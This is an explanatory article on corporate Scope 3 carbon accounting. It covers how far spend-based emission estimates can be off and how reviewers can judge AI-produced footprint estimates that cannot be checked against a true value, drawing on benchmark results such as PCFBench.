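# Overseeing AI-produced estimates that cannot be checked against a true value

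## What is an estimate without checkable ground truth, and how is one made?

Ground truth is the correct value of a quantity, known well enough to score an estimate against it. An estimate lacks checkable ground truth when nobody has such a value to compare it with. A weighbridge provides ground truth for a guess at a lorry's weight, but no instrument measures the total greenhouse gases that a manufacturer's suppliers, and their suppliers, released in producing what it bought in a year. Companies still publish estimates of these totals because investors, customers and regulators ask for them.

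AI systems now produce some of these totals, or parts of them. Most of these systems rely on language models, which are programs that are trained on large amounts of text and answer written requests in writing. A language model can return a carbon footprint for a bicycle in seconds, but it is much harder to establish whether the number deserves any trust. Corporate carbon accounting is a good place to study this problem because its estimates were uncheckable long before AI was involved, and it already has auditors who must reach a conclusion about them.

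### What a company counts

*The importance of multiregional accounting for corporate carbon emissions* (Davis, Dumit and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual division of a company's emissions into three scopes. Scope 1 covers the company's own activities, such as burning gas in its boilers. Scope 2 covers the electricity and heat it buys. Scope 3 covers everything else in its value chain, from the suppliers' furnaces to the customers' use of the product. Companies usually have good records for Scopes 1 and 2 but often lack them for Scope 3, which in many cases is the largest part of the total.

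The rules come from the GHG Protocol, a standard-setting body run by the World Business Council for Sustainable Development and the World Resources Institute, a research organisation. It issued its Scope 3 standard in 2011 and is now rewriting it; a progress update, *Scope 3 Standard Revisions* (2026), contains the draft changes. The standard splits Scope 3 into 15 categories, and the first, purchased goods and services, matters most here. Results are in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, which weights each gas by its warming effect relative to carbon dioxide.

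Almost every Scope 3 calculation multiplies an amount of something by an emission factor, which is the emissions assigned to one unit of it, such as a kilogram of steel or a dollar spent on freight. The factor may come from primary data, which describe the actual supplier or process, or it may be an industry average.

### Three reasons why nobody can check a figure

A forecast cannot be checked when it is made because the outcome has not happened yet. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026), a white paper on how companies can account for the AI services they buy, cites a projection by the electricity research institute EPRI that data centers will use between 9% and 17% of U.S. electricity by 2030, up from about 5% in 2025. Anyone will be able to check that range once the electricity statistics for 2030 are available. Forecasters can therefore build a track record, which users can consult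 when judging the next forecast.

Other true values exist but cost too much to obtain. A supplier could put meters on the fuel and power lines of the machines that make a particular part, and pay someone to inspect them. This is feasible for one supplier, but no buyer will pay for it across several thousand, each with suppliers of its own. Sometimes the obstacle is secrecy. According to the white paper, AI providers treat the energy their models consume, and the number of tokens (the small chunks of text that models read and write) they will serve, as commercially sensitive.

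No measurement would settle the remaining difficulty, which is how to divide emissions among products. Suppose a factory emits 1,000 tonnes a year, and perfect meters confirm it. The factory makes 900 tonnes of plain brackets and 100 tonnes of precision fittings, and each product brings in half the revenue. Dividing the emissions by weight assigns 100 tonnes to the fittings, while dividing them by revenue assigns 500. Under the GHG Protocol's current standard, a company may use physical factors such as mass or volume, or economic ones such as revenue, and the shares should add up to 100% of the factory's emissions. Both divisions meet these requirements, and the fivefold gap between them comes from the choice of convention.

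A standard that required everyone to use the same allocation convention would make compliance checkable, which would be valuable, but it would not reveal a correct value. GHG Protocol acknowledges that the current standard offers guidance on allocation but neither requires nor restricts any method. Two companies can therefore follow the rules, buy the same fittings from the same factory and report different emissions for them.

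A single estimate can have all of these difficulties at once. Training a large AI model releases emissions before anyone uses it, and a customer's footprint should presumably include some share of them. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* reports that no standard convention exists for spreading training emissions over a model's uses. They could be divided by the number of tokens the model will serve in its lifetime, but that number is partly a forecast and partly a figure the provider does not disclose. In the white paper's worked example, training makes up 32% to 56% of the customer's footprint, depending on the assumed lifetime volume.

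Most Scope 3 figures have a true value that is partly too expensive to measure and partly dependent on convention. A good part of any such figure refers to physical events that somebody with enough money and access could have measured. The rest depends on how people agree to divide shared emissions and where they stop counting. The balance shifts with the detail of the data. GHG Protocol ranks supplier data from figures for a whole corporation, through business unit, facility and production line, down to the single product. It advises companies to get the most product-specific data they can, because the buyer then has nothing left to allocate, though the supplier may still have had to divide a shared boiler's emissions among its products. A buyer can learn little about either activity from a total for a corporation that both manufactures goods and sells professional services. The draft revision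 would stop companies from allocating corporate-level totals unless a supplier's operations are fairly uniform.

### The oversight problem

When ground truth exists, a reviewer can compare answers with it and count the misses. This check is crude, but it can work even if the reviewer ignores how the answers were made. Without ground truth, the reviewer cannot score the answer and has to judge how a person or system made it: which data went in, why this factor was chosen over another, whether the arithmetic follows, and whether an equally defensible choice would have given a very different total.

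Ulissi, Dumit and colleagues (2025) faced this problem when they tried to write acceptance tests for AI tools in *Criteria for Credible AI-assisted Carbon Footprinting Systems*. They wrote that there is "rarely ground truth GHG emissions data available" and that experts do not always agree on how to model a given product. They decided against numerical accuracy targets that would apply to all systems, because benchmark datasets with known answers are not yet widely available. They also found that comparing only the final footprint with a published one was insufficient, since a system can reach an acceptable number for the wrong reasons. All six researchers work for Watershed, a company that was developing such a system and so has an interest in which tests the field adopts. But this finding makes it harder for vendors to show that their systems work, which is some reason to believe it.

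Auditors have worked under the same limitation for years. In a service called assurance, an independent practitioner examines reported information and gives a conclusion, at one of two levels of confidence, on whether it is free of material misstatements. These are errors that could change the decisions of the report's users. For a Scope 3 total, the practitioner gives that conclusion without learning the true number of tonnes. The evidence they can examine depends on the estimation method, so it helps to follow the most common one from start to finish.

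### The spend-based calculation

A spend-based estimate starts from the purchase ledger. The company assigns every line to an industry sector, adds up the money spent in each sector, multiplies by that sector's average emission factor and sums the results:

E = Σ s·f

Here E is total emissions, s is the money spent in one sector, f is that sector's emission factor in kilograms per dollar, and Σ means the sum over all sectors. Suppose a manufacturer spends 10 million dollars in a year.

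| Purchase | Spend (million dollars) | Factor (kg per dollar) | Emissions (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel parts | 4 | 0.8 | 3,200 |
| Electronic components | 3 | 0.3 | 900 |
| Software and services | 2 | 0.1 | 200 |
| Freight | 1 | 0.6 | 600 |
| **Total** | **10** | | **4,900** |

The factors are illustrative round numbers. Steel parts account for 40% of the spending and 65% of the emissions, so a reviewer checking this total would mostly want to know about the steel.

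Real factors come from an input–output model, a table of what industries buy from one another. National statistical offices compile such tables in money, and environmental researchers add the emissions of each industry. The factors then follow from one line of matrix algebra:

f = e(I − A)⁻¹

In this formula, f is the list of factors, one for each sector. e is the list of direct emissions, meaning what each sector releases from its own chimneys and vehicles per dollar of output. A is the table of purchases. Each column shows how many cents a sector spends on the products of every sector, including its own, to make one dollar of output. I is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and it represents the dollar of output itself.

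The inverse is there because supply chains have no natural end. If x is the total output of each sector and y is what final customers buy, then x = Ax + y, because output has to cover both the purchases industries make from one another (Ax) and those of final customers. Solving for x gives x = (I − A)⁻¹y. Davis and colleagues use the same derivation with slightly different letters. (I − A)⁻¹, known as the Leontief inverse, equals the endless sum I + A + A² + A³ + .... The terms represent the dollar of output, the purchases needed to make it, the purchases needed to make those, and so on up the chain.

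A toy economy with two sectors shows where a factor of 0.8 for steel parts could come from. Suppose steelmakers directly release 0.4 kg per dollar of output, and buy 10 cents of steel and 20 cents of electricity to produce it. Suppose power stations release 1.6 kg per dollar and, for simplicity, buy nothing. The first round of purchases adds 0.04 kg from the steel and 0.32 kg from the electricity, or 0.36 kg in all. Making that 10 cents of steel takes another round of purchases a tenth the size, which adds 0.036 kg, the next adds 0.0036 kg, and so on. The total, including the direct emissions, converges on 0.8 kg, half of which comes from suppliers' emissions rather than the steelmaker's own.

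Real models do this for hundreds of sectors. The U.S. Environmental Protection Agency's model, USEEIO, has 411 sectors and treats every product as if it were made in the United States. CEDA, which Davis and colleagues used, has 400 sectors and distinguishes between countries. In both models, a factor describes the average dollar in a sector, not a particular supplier.

Before multiplying, the company has to convert its spending to the currency and price year of the emission factors. *Supply Chain Greenhouse Gas Emission Factors for U.S. Commodities* (2025), a widely available set derived from USEEIO, gives kilograms per 2024 U.S. dollar. Suppose steel parts rose 10% in price between 2024 and 2026, and the manufacturer paid 4.4 million dollars for them in 2026. It should enter 4 million dollars. Without the correction, it would report 3,520 tonnes instead of 3,200 for the same amount of steel.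 Purchases in euros also need an exchange rate, and the result depends on whether the company removes euro-area inflation and then converts at the 2024 rate, or converts at today's rate and then removes U.S. inflation. The price a buyer pays also includes wholesale and transport margins, while a plain factor refers to the producer's output, so the dataset includes a version of the factors with margins. The figures in the table above assume that the company has already made all these corrections.

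No correction changes the fact that a spend-based estimate uses money in place of physical quantity. If the manufacturer negotiates a 10% discount on the same steel parts, its estimate falls by 320 tonnes, but actual emissions stay the same. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* gives a less obvious example, in which a company spends 100,000 dollars a year on access to an advanced AI model. The spend-based method yields 13.4 tonnes. A calculation from the number of tokens and their modelled energy use yields 3.7 to 5.4 tonnes, and one from per-token figures supplied by the provider yields 3.2 to 4.5. The spend-based figure is higher because the company pays a premium price, so each dollar buys less electricity than the sector average implies. If the provider subsidized its customers, the spend-based figure could be too low instead. The example is stylized rather than measured, but the same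 mechanism applies to any purchase whose price is unusual for its sector.

### How many companies rely on averages

The method is dominant because a company can apply it to every purchase with records it already keeps. Davis and colleagues looked at 10,867 companies that disclosed emissions in 2023 to CDP, an organisation that collects environmental data from companies. Of the 4,446 that reported emissions from purchased goods and services, 2,800 (63%) said they had used a spend-based approach. According to Watershed's *New data shows continued decoupling of business growth and greenhouse gas emissions*, USEEIO and CEDA together underlie roughly 65% of corporate Scope 3 measurements worldwide. Watershed developed the current CEDA, so this is a vendor's estimate of its own product's reach. If it is roughly right, a flaw in both datasets would affect most of the world's corporate Scope 3 totals,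 and two companies' figures may agree only because they used the same table. According to Stanford University's *What most corporate carbon reports get wrong, and how to fix them*, the EPA closed its modelling work in August 2025, and an effort called Cornerstone took over the upkeep of the datasets and plans to release a merged global model in late 2026.

Primary data remain rare. In September 2026 EcoVadis (2026), which rates suppliers on sustainability, published its *Carbon Action Report* with the consultancy Kearney, drawing on more than 56,000 companies it had assessed over the previous year. Wright (2026) reported in *Unreliable supplier data may cause companies to underestimate supply chain emissions* that only 4% of these companies use primary supplier data to calculate their Scope 3 footprint, and that most either rely on industry averages or do not report Scope 3 at all. *80% of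 Tier 1 Suppliers Have No Process for Managing Sustainability Risks* (EcoVadis, 2026) found that 73% of rated companies did not report upstream Scope 3 emissions. Assuming the two populations are about the same, roughly one in seven of the companies that do report uses primary data.

EcoVadis has a commercial interest in this finding. It sells supplier carbon ratings and primary emissions data, and two weeks before the report's release it announced a partnership with the software company CO2 AI to move their joint customers beyond spend-based estimates (Wright, 2026, *EcoVadis and CO2 AI partner to advance Scope 3 transparency*). Kearney sells advice to companies. The commercial interest matters most for the report's headline claim that companies with unreliable data may be underestimating their footprint by up to three times. It matters less for the 4%, which measures what companies do,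 and the CDP disclosures also show heavy reliance on averages. However, the 4% covers only companies that EcoVadis rates, which may not resemble companies in general.

### Where AI enters

AI can be used at several points in this calculation, and the choice of point matters for oversight. The least intrusive use is sorting ledger lines into sectors. A ledger may contain tens of thousands of entries in several languages, full of abbreviations and misspellings, and somebody has to decide whether "ctrl unit brkt assy" is a steel part or an electronic component. *Scope3Trace* (2026), a paper on extracting Scope 3 data from company reports, describes related work in which a language model infers a whole company's sector from its reports, and the rest of the calculation uses ordinary sector factors.

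Sorting mistakes are hard to see in the total. Suppose a model misclassifies 500,000 dollars of electronic components as steel parts. The factor for that money rises from 0.3 to 0.8, and the manufacturer's estimated footprint rises from 4,900 to 5,150 tonnes. The multiplication is still correct, the spending still adds up to 10 million, and 5,150 looks plausible, so only someone who reads the ledger line would notice the mistake.

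A second use is choosing emission factors, especially when a company moves from dollars to kilograms of material. Ulissi and colleagues report that ecoinvent, a common database, has upwards of 2,000 reference products, that an expert needs ten minutes or more to match one material to one of them, and that a large company may buy more than 10,000 materials. Matching them all by hand would take around 1,700 hours, about a year's work for one person. Experts don't always match the same material to the same product, so when a reviewer marks a model's choices against one expert's, the result partly reflects that expert's judgement.

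When no dataset matches a product, an AI model can also fill the gap by writing a synthetic bill of materials, a plausible list of what the product contains and in what quantities. It can then estimate the energy, transport and waste involved in making the product. The model then supplies quantities as well as labels. A reviewer who finds "1.2 kg aluminium" in such a list has no purchase record to compare it with, but may be able to take the product apart and weigh the pieces.

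In the most extreme case, a language model produces the whole figure from a description. *Eco-Amazon* (2026) used this method to attach product carbon footprints (the emissions attributed to one product over a stated part of its life) to items in online shopping datasets. Under its prompt, the model must first look for an official footprint from the manufacturer and, if it finds none, estimate one from the product's description, following named accounting standards. The model must also label each answer as a manufacturer's report or an estimation. That label is useful, but the model generates it along with the number, so anyone who wants to rely on it has to find the manufacturer's report. *Trading Engagement for Sustainability* (2026) also estimated footprints for Amazon products, but its system searches for similar items before the language model gives its estimate, so the answer draws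 on retrieved evidence as well as on the model's training. The paper then used the estimates to re-rank product recommendations.

Companies already use AI for work related to these figures. MHL News' *Tier 1 Suppliers Not Managing Their Sustainability Risks* cites a 2026 EcoVadis survey in which 68% of corporate buyers had deployed AI tools in their sustainable procurement programmes, and 62% of those buyers named validating carbon data as a top application. But 30% of suppliers provided no carbon data to validate, which gives buyers a reason to have the tools estimate it instead.

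The difference between these uses matters to the person who has to sign off the result. The 4,900 tonnes in the table is based on four amounts of money, four factors and a ledger, and a reviewer can question any of them. If a language model reads a paragraph about the same manufacturer and answers "about 4,900 tonnes", the reviewer has only the paragraph, the prompt and the answer to examine.

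## How far off are spend-based emissions estimates?

A spend-based estimate can go wrong in four ways, which matter to different people. An investor comparing companies needs to know whether the total is biased, so that it tends to be too high or too low. A buyer choosing between two steelmakers cares about scatter, the error for a single supplier, which can be large even when the total is about right. A company deciding where to cut emissions needs the estimate to rank its largest sources correctly. Anyone tracking progress needs the estimate to fall when a supplier emits less.

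In published comparisons, spend-based estimates typically differ by tens of percent for a whole organisation and by several times for a single supplier or product. Almost none of the researchers had true values to check against, so they compared one estimate with another. The gaps they found are therefore not error rates, but they do set some limits on how accurate the estimates can be.

### Bias in the total

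The best-documented source of bias is the assumption in single-region models, such as USEEIO, that every purchase is domestic. Of the 624 companies that told CDP which kind of input–output model they used, 75% used a single-region model.

Davis and colleagues isolated the effect by running two versions of the same model, CEDA. The multiregional version distinguishes 65 countries and a "rest of world" region. To build the single-region version, they treated all imports as if American factories had made them. Both versions have the same sectors, so the gap between them comes from their assumptions about where goods are made. The researchers applied both to all 5,450 companies that had reported their revenues to CDP in 2023. The single-region version gave upstream emissions of 12.2 billion tonnes and the multiregional version gave 14.1 billion, a gap of 2.0 billion before rounding. (Stanford's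 press release mentions "more than 400 companies", which does not match the paper.)

The paper describes the gap as 9.7% of all the emissions these companies reported to CDP, not only the upstream ones. The gap is an increase of about 16% over the single-region estimate. The 2.0 billion tonnes also includes some double counting, because emissions from the same furnace can be counted in the Scope 3 totals of several companies along a supply chain.

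The average conceals large differences between industries. For the ten industries that most often disclose to CDP, switching to the multiregional model raised the estimated emissions from purchased goods and services by these amounts:

| Industry of the reporting company | Increase |
|---|---|
| Structural products | 71.3% |
| Construction machinery | 69.7% |
| Fabricated metal | 50.6% |
| Electronic components | 39.3% |
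| Software publishing | 13.3% |
| Truck transportation | 10.5% |
| Business support services | 10.1% |
| Financial investments | 6.8% |
| Chemical products | 2.2% |
| Plastics | 1.2% |

If the manufacturer with 4,900 tonnes were a typical fabricated-metal company, the switch would raise its estimate to about 7,400. In the industries whose estimates rise most, much of the increase comes from energy-intensive materials, such as iron, steel and resin, made in countries with carbon-intensive energy. China alone accounts for an extra 973 million tonnes. But the single-region model overstates emissions in some countries with cleaner energy, including France and Brazil, and it gives the higher factor in 29 of the 400 sectors (7%), including plastic bottles and pesticides.

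The multiregional figure is probably closer to the truth. The "made in America" assumption is false for a company that buys Chinese steel. Davis and colleagues also compared factors for cement, steel and electricity with published values for particular countries, and the multiregional version matched them much better. But for 60 of the 65 countries, the available tables have only broad sectors, which the modellers split using the detailed structure of a similar economy. The version Davis and colleagues used also leaves out emissions from land-use change, such as clearing forest to grow soybeans.

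Several of the authors work for Watershed, which develops CEDA, and Davis chairs the company's science advisory board. Watershed therefore benefits if customers consider single-region models inadequate. The direction of the bias still seems secure, because earlier research had already found that goods imported into the United States, Japan and Europe are more emissions-intensive than domestic ones. Its size is less certain. In Trellis' *Why switching to a better supply-chain model can cause emissions estimates to spike* (2026), a Watershed co-author says that estimates typically rise by 20% to 40% among clients that switch, but those clients may import more than most companies do.

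A hospital study suggests the opposite. In *A new heuristic framework for estimating indirect (Scope 3) emissions*, Sawant, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined a year of purchases by the University of California, San Francisco's medical centre, which bought 25,959 products for 293 million dollars. A spend-based calculation with factors based on the EPA's model gave about 84,000 tonnes. The researchers then made an estimate from physical quantities. They selected 1,018 products that accounted for much of the spending or volume, and found weights and materials for 492 of them. For each of those 492, they calculated the emissions from making its main material, then used published assessments of similar products to scale the result up to the product's whole life.

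They still had to extend the sample to everything the hospital bought. Scaling by money spent gave about 64,000 tonnes, while scaling by number of items gave about 44,000. The spend-based figure is about 20,000 tonnes above the higher of these two physical estimates, but the physical estimates also differ from each other by about 20,000 tonnes. The physical method also depends on strong assumptions, especially about how much of a product's footprint comes from its material.

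If both studies are roughly right, no standard correction will fix a spend-based total, because American single-region factors seem too low for companies that import metal goods and too high for a hospital that buys expensive devices.

### Scatter for a single supplier

The comparison closest to measured data is NQA's *Understanding The Accuracy Of Spend Based Emission Factors In GHG Accounting* (2025). NQA, a certification company, took the Scope 1 and 2 emissions it had verified for more than 50 clients in 28 industries and compared them with average factors for those industries. Emissions were below the factor for 77% of clients, by a median of 88%. For a supplier that far below, the factor gives roughly eight times its actual emissions. The other 23% were above the factor, by a median of 126% and a mean of 623%.

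The two sides of this comparison cover different emissions, so the figures are weaker evidence than they appear that spend-based estimates are usually much too high. NQA took its factors from the UK's Office for National Statistics, which calculates direct emissions per pound of gross value added. The clients' figures also include emissions from the electricity they bought. Neither side includes emissions from the supplier's own suppliers, which a Scope 3 factor is supposed to cover.

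The denominator, gross value added, causes a larger problem. The ONS defines it as the value of what an industry produces minus the cost of the inputs it uses up. Suppose a supplier has sales of £10 million, buys inputs for £6 million and directly emits 400 tonnes. It emits 0.1 kg per pound of value added but only 0.04 kg per pound of sales. If its customers multiplied 0.1 by what they paid, they would count 1,000 tonnes in total, 2.5 times what the supplier emitted. NQA describes the factors as spend-based but does not say whether it multiplied them by sales or by value added. The UK government also publishes spend-based factors derived from an input–output model, according to Climatiq's *Understanding Spend-Based Data Sources*, but NQA did not test those.

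When a few suppliers in an industry emit far more than the rest, most emit less than the average, so even a perfect factor overstates their emissions. If ten suppliers have equal sales, and nine emit 20 tonnes each while the tenth emits 820, the average is 100 tonnes. A factor based on that average overstates the emissions of nine suppliers fivefold and puts the tenth at about an eighth of its true figure, but it gives the right total for all ten. NQA's results are similar, with many companies well below the factor and a few enormously above it. These results are therefore decent evidence that emissions vary widely within industries, but weak evidence that the factors are biased.

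How much scatter matters depends on how many suppliers a company has. If the errors are independent and the suppliers are equally large, the relative error of the total is the error for one supplier divided by the square root of their number:

error of total = σ / √n

Here σ is the typical error for one supplier, as a share of its estimate, and n is the number of suppliers. With a typical error of 100% and 100 suppliers, the total is uncertain by about 10%. But steel parts make up 65% of the manufacturer's 4,900 tonnes. If they all come from one steelmaker, the same 100% error makes the total uncertain by at least 65%. Errors in a shared factor do not cancel, however many suppliers there are.

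The scatter between products is also large. In *Environmental Impact of Machinery and Equipment*, Liu, Jiang and Hertwich compared factors for machinery from three sources. EXIOBASE is a multiregional input–output model with only seven machinery sectors. National input–output models for the United States, China, Japan and South Korea divide the same goods into 28 to 94 sectors. The third source, ecoinvent, is process-based, meaning its compilers list the materials and energy needed to make a particular product and add up the emissions.

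The finer American sectors ranged from 0.29 to 3.7 times the corresponding EXIOBASE figure, and one Korean sector was a hundred times lower. The correlation between the national models and ecoinvent was close to zero. Taken literally, this means a sector's average factor gives almost no information about a particular machine's footprint per euro. The process-based factors were often higher, although researchers usually expect them to be lower because nobody can list every process in a supply chain.

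Liu and colleagues could not tell how much of this reflects real differences between machines. They had to convert ecoinvent's emissions per machine into emissions per euro using the database's own prices, which may be wrong. If ecoinvent lists a machine at half its real price, the machine's calculated emissions per euro double. Ecoinvent may also overrepresent high-emission products that few people buy. Its product-level detail therefore doesn't make it a reliable standard for judging the averages.

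### Registering real reductions

If a steelmaker switches to renewable electricity, its customers' spend-based estimates do not change until the industry average does, and then every other steelmaker's customers get the same reduction. If the steelmaker raises its prices to pay for the switch, its customers' estimates go up.

Supplier data only partly solve this problem. Dell divides a supplier's reported emissions by its revenue and multiplies the result by what Dell spent there. *Supply Chain Emission Hotspot and Allocation Method Analysis* (Kosolpatanadurong and Gupta, 2024), a Massachusetts Institute of Technology project with Dell, tests this method on an invented supplier. The supplier sells four products, and the buyer takes half of its laptop displays and nothing else. The supplier cuts emissions from making displays from 1,400 to 1,000 tonnes and raises their price from 200 to 250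 dollars. The buyer's share of display emissions falls from 700 to 500 tonnes, but the method's estimate rises from 1,881 to 2,327 tonnes. The estimate is too high because the supplier's other products emit more per dollar, and it rises because the buyer now accounts for more of the supplier's revenue. A pure spend-based estimate would have risen by 25%, in line with the price.

The prices of goods the buyer never purchased also affect the estimate. In another of their cases, the supplier halves the price of a different product, and the buyer's estimate rises by 44% although the displays have not changed.

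A model can also get the trend wrong for a whole industry. Davis and colleagues compared two models of selected Indian industries from 2010 to 2020. The multiregional model showed upstream emissions per dollar of revenue rising, while the model based on American data showed them falling. They argue that reliable year-to-year changes matter more for planning reductions than an accurate total in any one year.

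A supplier's own footprint, which seems the obvious standard for checking these trends, may also be unstable. Trellis's *Volatile company carbon footprints skew Scope 3 estimates, study finds* (2025) describes a white paper by ctrl+s, a Berlin climate-technology company, and researchers at the University of St. Gallen. They tracked the footprints that 62 European companies had disclosed to CDP for five years from a 2018 baseline. All 62 were highly volatile. Philips's total emissions nearly doubled in one year, then dropped below the baseline the next.

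Such swings can come from acquisitions, sales of divisions, new product lines or changes in accounting methods, which don't necessarily change the emissions from making the part a customer buys. Moritz Nill, the chief executive of ctrl+s, told Trellis he was sure that reduction measures had not caused the swings, because their effect is more like 2% a year. The team had not yet traced the causes. In an article for illuminem, Nill adds that the companies all had CDP's top rating and science-based climate targets. Ordinary suppliers' footprints are probably no steadier than those of these top-rated companies. Kosolpatanadurong and Gupta also found that Dell's suppliers of the same commodity reported very different emissions, and that the differences were inconsistent over time.

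Nill recommends keeping average factors and adjusting them for reduction measures that suppliers can document. This advice serves the commercial interests of ctrl+s, which, as Nill explained in an interview with CleanTechnica (2025), sells a platform for calculating and reducing supply-chain footprints. The evidence of volatility comes from the companies' own disclosures, so the commercial interest casts less doubt on it than on the remedy. The volatility also means that when a supplier's footprint differs from a spend-based estimate, the supplier's figure may be the one that is wrong.

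### Finding the largest sources

Defenders of averages mostly accept these faults. They argue that a company needs rough estimates before it can decide where to collect better data, and that only averages can cover everything it buys. Erasmus MC, the hospital studied in *The carbon footprint of a Dutch academic hospital*, used almost 900,000 products in 2021, far too many to assess individually. In Stanford University's press release, Davis agreed that perfect supply-chain data would be better than any of these models, but saw little prospect of getting it without much stricter regulation than anyone is proposing. Climatiq's *The science behind spend-based emission factors* (2025) also presents these factors as a starting point, though Climatiq supplies them and so has a stake in their use.

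This defence works if the differences between purchases are larger than the errors in their factors. The manufacturer's steel parts account for 3,200 tonnes and its software and services for 200, so the factors would have to be wrong by a combined sixteenfold to reverse their order. An error of 50% could reverse the order of its electronic components (900 tonnes) and freight (600). A manager can therefore start with the steel, but shouldn't rely much on the order of electronics and freight.

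The defence is weaker when many different products fall into a few sectors. At the San Francisco hospital, more than 25,000 products matched only a handful of sectors, so price largely determined the ranking. The spend-based method ranked spine implants first and personal care products, which include wipes and cleansing cloths, eleventh out of 44 categories. Both physical estimates ranked personal care products first. Six of the spend-based method's eleven largest categories were also in the top eleven of the physical estimate scaled by money, and four were in the top eleven of the one scaled by quantity. Two random lists of eleven would have about three categories in common.

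The physical estimates are also least secure for the implants. Sawant and colleagues excluded products with unusually high prices for their category, and they say that spine implants need further investigation. Another type of implant was in the top quarter when they scaled by money but in the bottom quarter when they scaled by quantity. The study gives the hospital little reason to ignore its implants, though it probably should look at its wipes too.

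Better averages can also change how emissions sources rank. In the comparison by Davis and colleagues, the multiregional model often ranked manufacturing sectors higher, so a company using American averages might start with the wrong suppliers. A paper in the journal One Earth, supported by the climate-technology company Neutreeno, makes a broader criticism. According to Sustainability Online's *Corporate carbon accounting needs to change to improve emissions reductions*, the paper argues that relying on industry averages makes it harder for companies to see where they can cut emissions.

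Many organisations use spend-based averages for more than initial screening. In *Sustainable innovation or merely reporting*, Essouid, Zobel and colleagues (2026) reviewed 54 case studies of emissions from purchasing. They consider spending data sufficient for screening and for overheads such as commuting, which a company can do little to control. But they found that studies often used it even when their goals required more detail, and that the choice of method seemed to depend more on the available data than on the goal.

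### What disagreement reveals about error

Suppose two estimates of the same quantity differ by 40,000 tonnes, as the highest and lowest hospital figures do. Wherever the true value lies, at least one of them must be wrong by 20,000 tonnes or more, half the gap. If A and B are the estimates and T is the unknown true value, then:

|A − B| ≤ |A − T| + |B − T|

The two errors on the right add up to at least the gap on the left, so the larger error must be at least half the gap. This minimum can be calculated without knowing T, but it does not show which estimate is worse. It also requires both estimates to describe the same quantity, so it cannot be applied to NQA's comparison. For the part of a footprint that depends on convention, both estimates must also follow the same convention.

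The difference between two estimates doesn't limit how wrong they could be, because both could be too low. The two versions of CEDA share most of their underlying data, so an error common to both doesn't show up in the difference between them. This let Davis and colleagues isolate the effect of one assumption, but the 16% they measured is not the total error of a spend-based estimate.

An isolated disagreement can still help locate a mistake. EXIOBASE's figures for Korean office machinery were 4.8 to 5.9 million kg per million euros, while its figures for other Korean machinery sectors were all below 0.8 million. When Liu and colleagues substituted emissions data from Korea's national model, the anomaly disappeared. They concluded, without knowing the correct value, that EXIOBASE's emissions data for that sector probably contain an error.

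Investors face the same problem when they buy emissions data. Swinkels and Markwat (2023), in *Corporate carbon emissions data for equity and bond portfolios*, compared four commercial providers and found similar figures for Scopes 1 and 2 but sometimes substantial differences for Scope 3. *Discrepancies in Corporate GHG Emissions Data* reports smaller inconsistencies among three providers for Scope 1 than for Scopes 2 and 3. These findings are consistent with estimation causing much of the disagreement, because companies have better records of their own fuel use than of their suppliers'.

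Data providers also disagree on values that companies reported themselves, so estimation is not the only cause of the differences. Nguyen, Diaz-Rainey and colleagues (2022), in *Scope 3 Emissions*, compared Bloomberg, Refinitiv Eikon and ISS and found that only 68% of these data points were identical. Anyone can check these values against what the company published. Some of the mismatches may come from restated figures or different reporting years, but others could be copying or classification errors that a reviewer could find and correct.

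A company's published total is a poor standard for judging an estimate, because it may omit the categories that matter most. MSCI's *Material, But Missing* used business sector to identify the two most important Scope 3 categories for each company in a broad global share index. As of May 2025, only 13% of the companies reported on them. An estimate that covers those categories may be well above the published total and still be more accurate.

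Providers may also agree more without becoming more accurate. The asset manager UBP told Funds Europe that the correlation between providers' Scope 3 data across its portfolios was once close to zero and has since risen significantly, which it credits to fuller company reporting and converging methods. Fuller reporting gives providers more information about what companies emit, but converging methods would raise the correlation even if every provider had adopted the same wrong emission factor.

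## How good are the emissions estimates that AI systems produce?

Researchers who test AI footprint estimates also have to compare them with other estimates, usually the declared total, which is the footprint that a manufacturer or an expert has published for a product. A test score therefore measures agreement with a published estimate, and it means little unless the researchers say how close an answer had to be to count as a match.

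Vendors often leave this out. Trellis' *Why AI carbon footprinting tools are prone to misleading results* reports that one software company, Terrascope, claims 70% accuracy without any data from suppliers. This could mean that the average estimate is off by 30%, or that 70% of estimates fall within some unstated margin. Published tests are usually clearer. Some give the share of estimates within a factor of two, meaning between half and double the declared total. Others give the mean absolute percentage error:

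MAPE = (100/n) Σ |E − D| / D

Here E is the AI system's estimate, D is the declared total and n is the number of products. If one estimate is 10% too low and another is 30% too high, the MAPE is 20%. The measure is asymmetric because an estimate can be at most 100% too low but can be too high by any amount.

### Totals and steps

*PCFBench* (2026), a benchmark that researchers at Watershed published in August, scores the steps of an estimate as well as the total. It has 614 items in six tasks, with answers labelled by experts. The tasks include breaking a product into components, retrieving data, matching materials to database entries and extracting numbers from documents. Some items leave out information an analyst would want, and others contain conflicting sources. The researchers tested eight of the most capable models available at the time, from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google and OpenAI.

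According to Trellis, the models had to estimate footprints for 175 products from sectors such as materials, chemicals and textiles. The strongest model came within a factor of two of the declared total for 77% of products. When the models built the footprint step by step, the rate fell to between 37% and 58%. No model was best across the benchmark.

A factor of two is a lenient standard. If a product's declared total is 100 kg, any estimate from 50 to 200 kg passes, so two products with the same declared total could get estimates that differ fourfold and both pass. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, centred on the declared total, a pass rate of 77% would mean that half the estimates are off by a factor of 1.5 or more. For the step-by-step footprints, the corresponding factor would be between 1.8 and 2.6. Estimates this rough can distinguish a laptop from a paper cup,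 but they are not much help in choosing between two laptops.

Models give less accurate answers when they show their work, which *PCFBench* attributes to errors that accumulate from one step to the next. If a model's figures for a component's mass and emission factor are each 1.5 times the correct value, their product is 2.25 times the correct value. A model that answers directly avoids this multiplication. It may instead rely on footprints of similar products in its training data, or remember the product's declared total. Either would help more with familiar products than with new ones.

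Only 45% to 75% of the step-by-step footprints satisfied conservation of mass. A kettle that weighs 1 kg cannot contain 0.7 kg of steel, 0.5 kg of plastic and 0.2 kg of copper, but models often made this kind of mistake. This is probably the most reliable result in the benchmark, because it would hold even if every declared total were wrong. It is also a weak test, since a parts list can add up to the right weight and still name the wrong materials. Reviewers can check estimates from any source against physical constraints like this one.

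Watershed's commercial interest matters here too, because vendors of specialised tools benefit when general-purpose models do badly. But the researchers released the dataset and scoring code, so competitors and customers can repeat the test. They also designed the test to work on specialised tools, including Watershed's own. Trellis gives no score for that tool, although Watershed has tested its mapping tool separately. The published scores cover models available by August 2026, and newer ones may do better.

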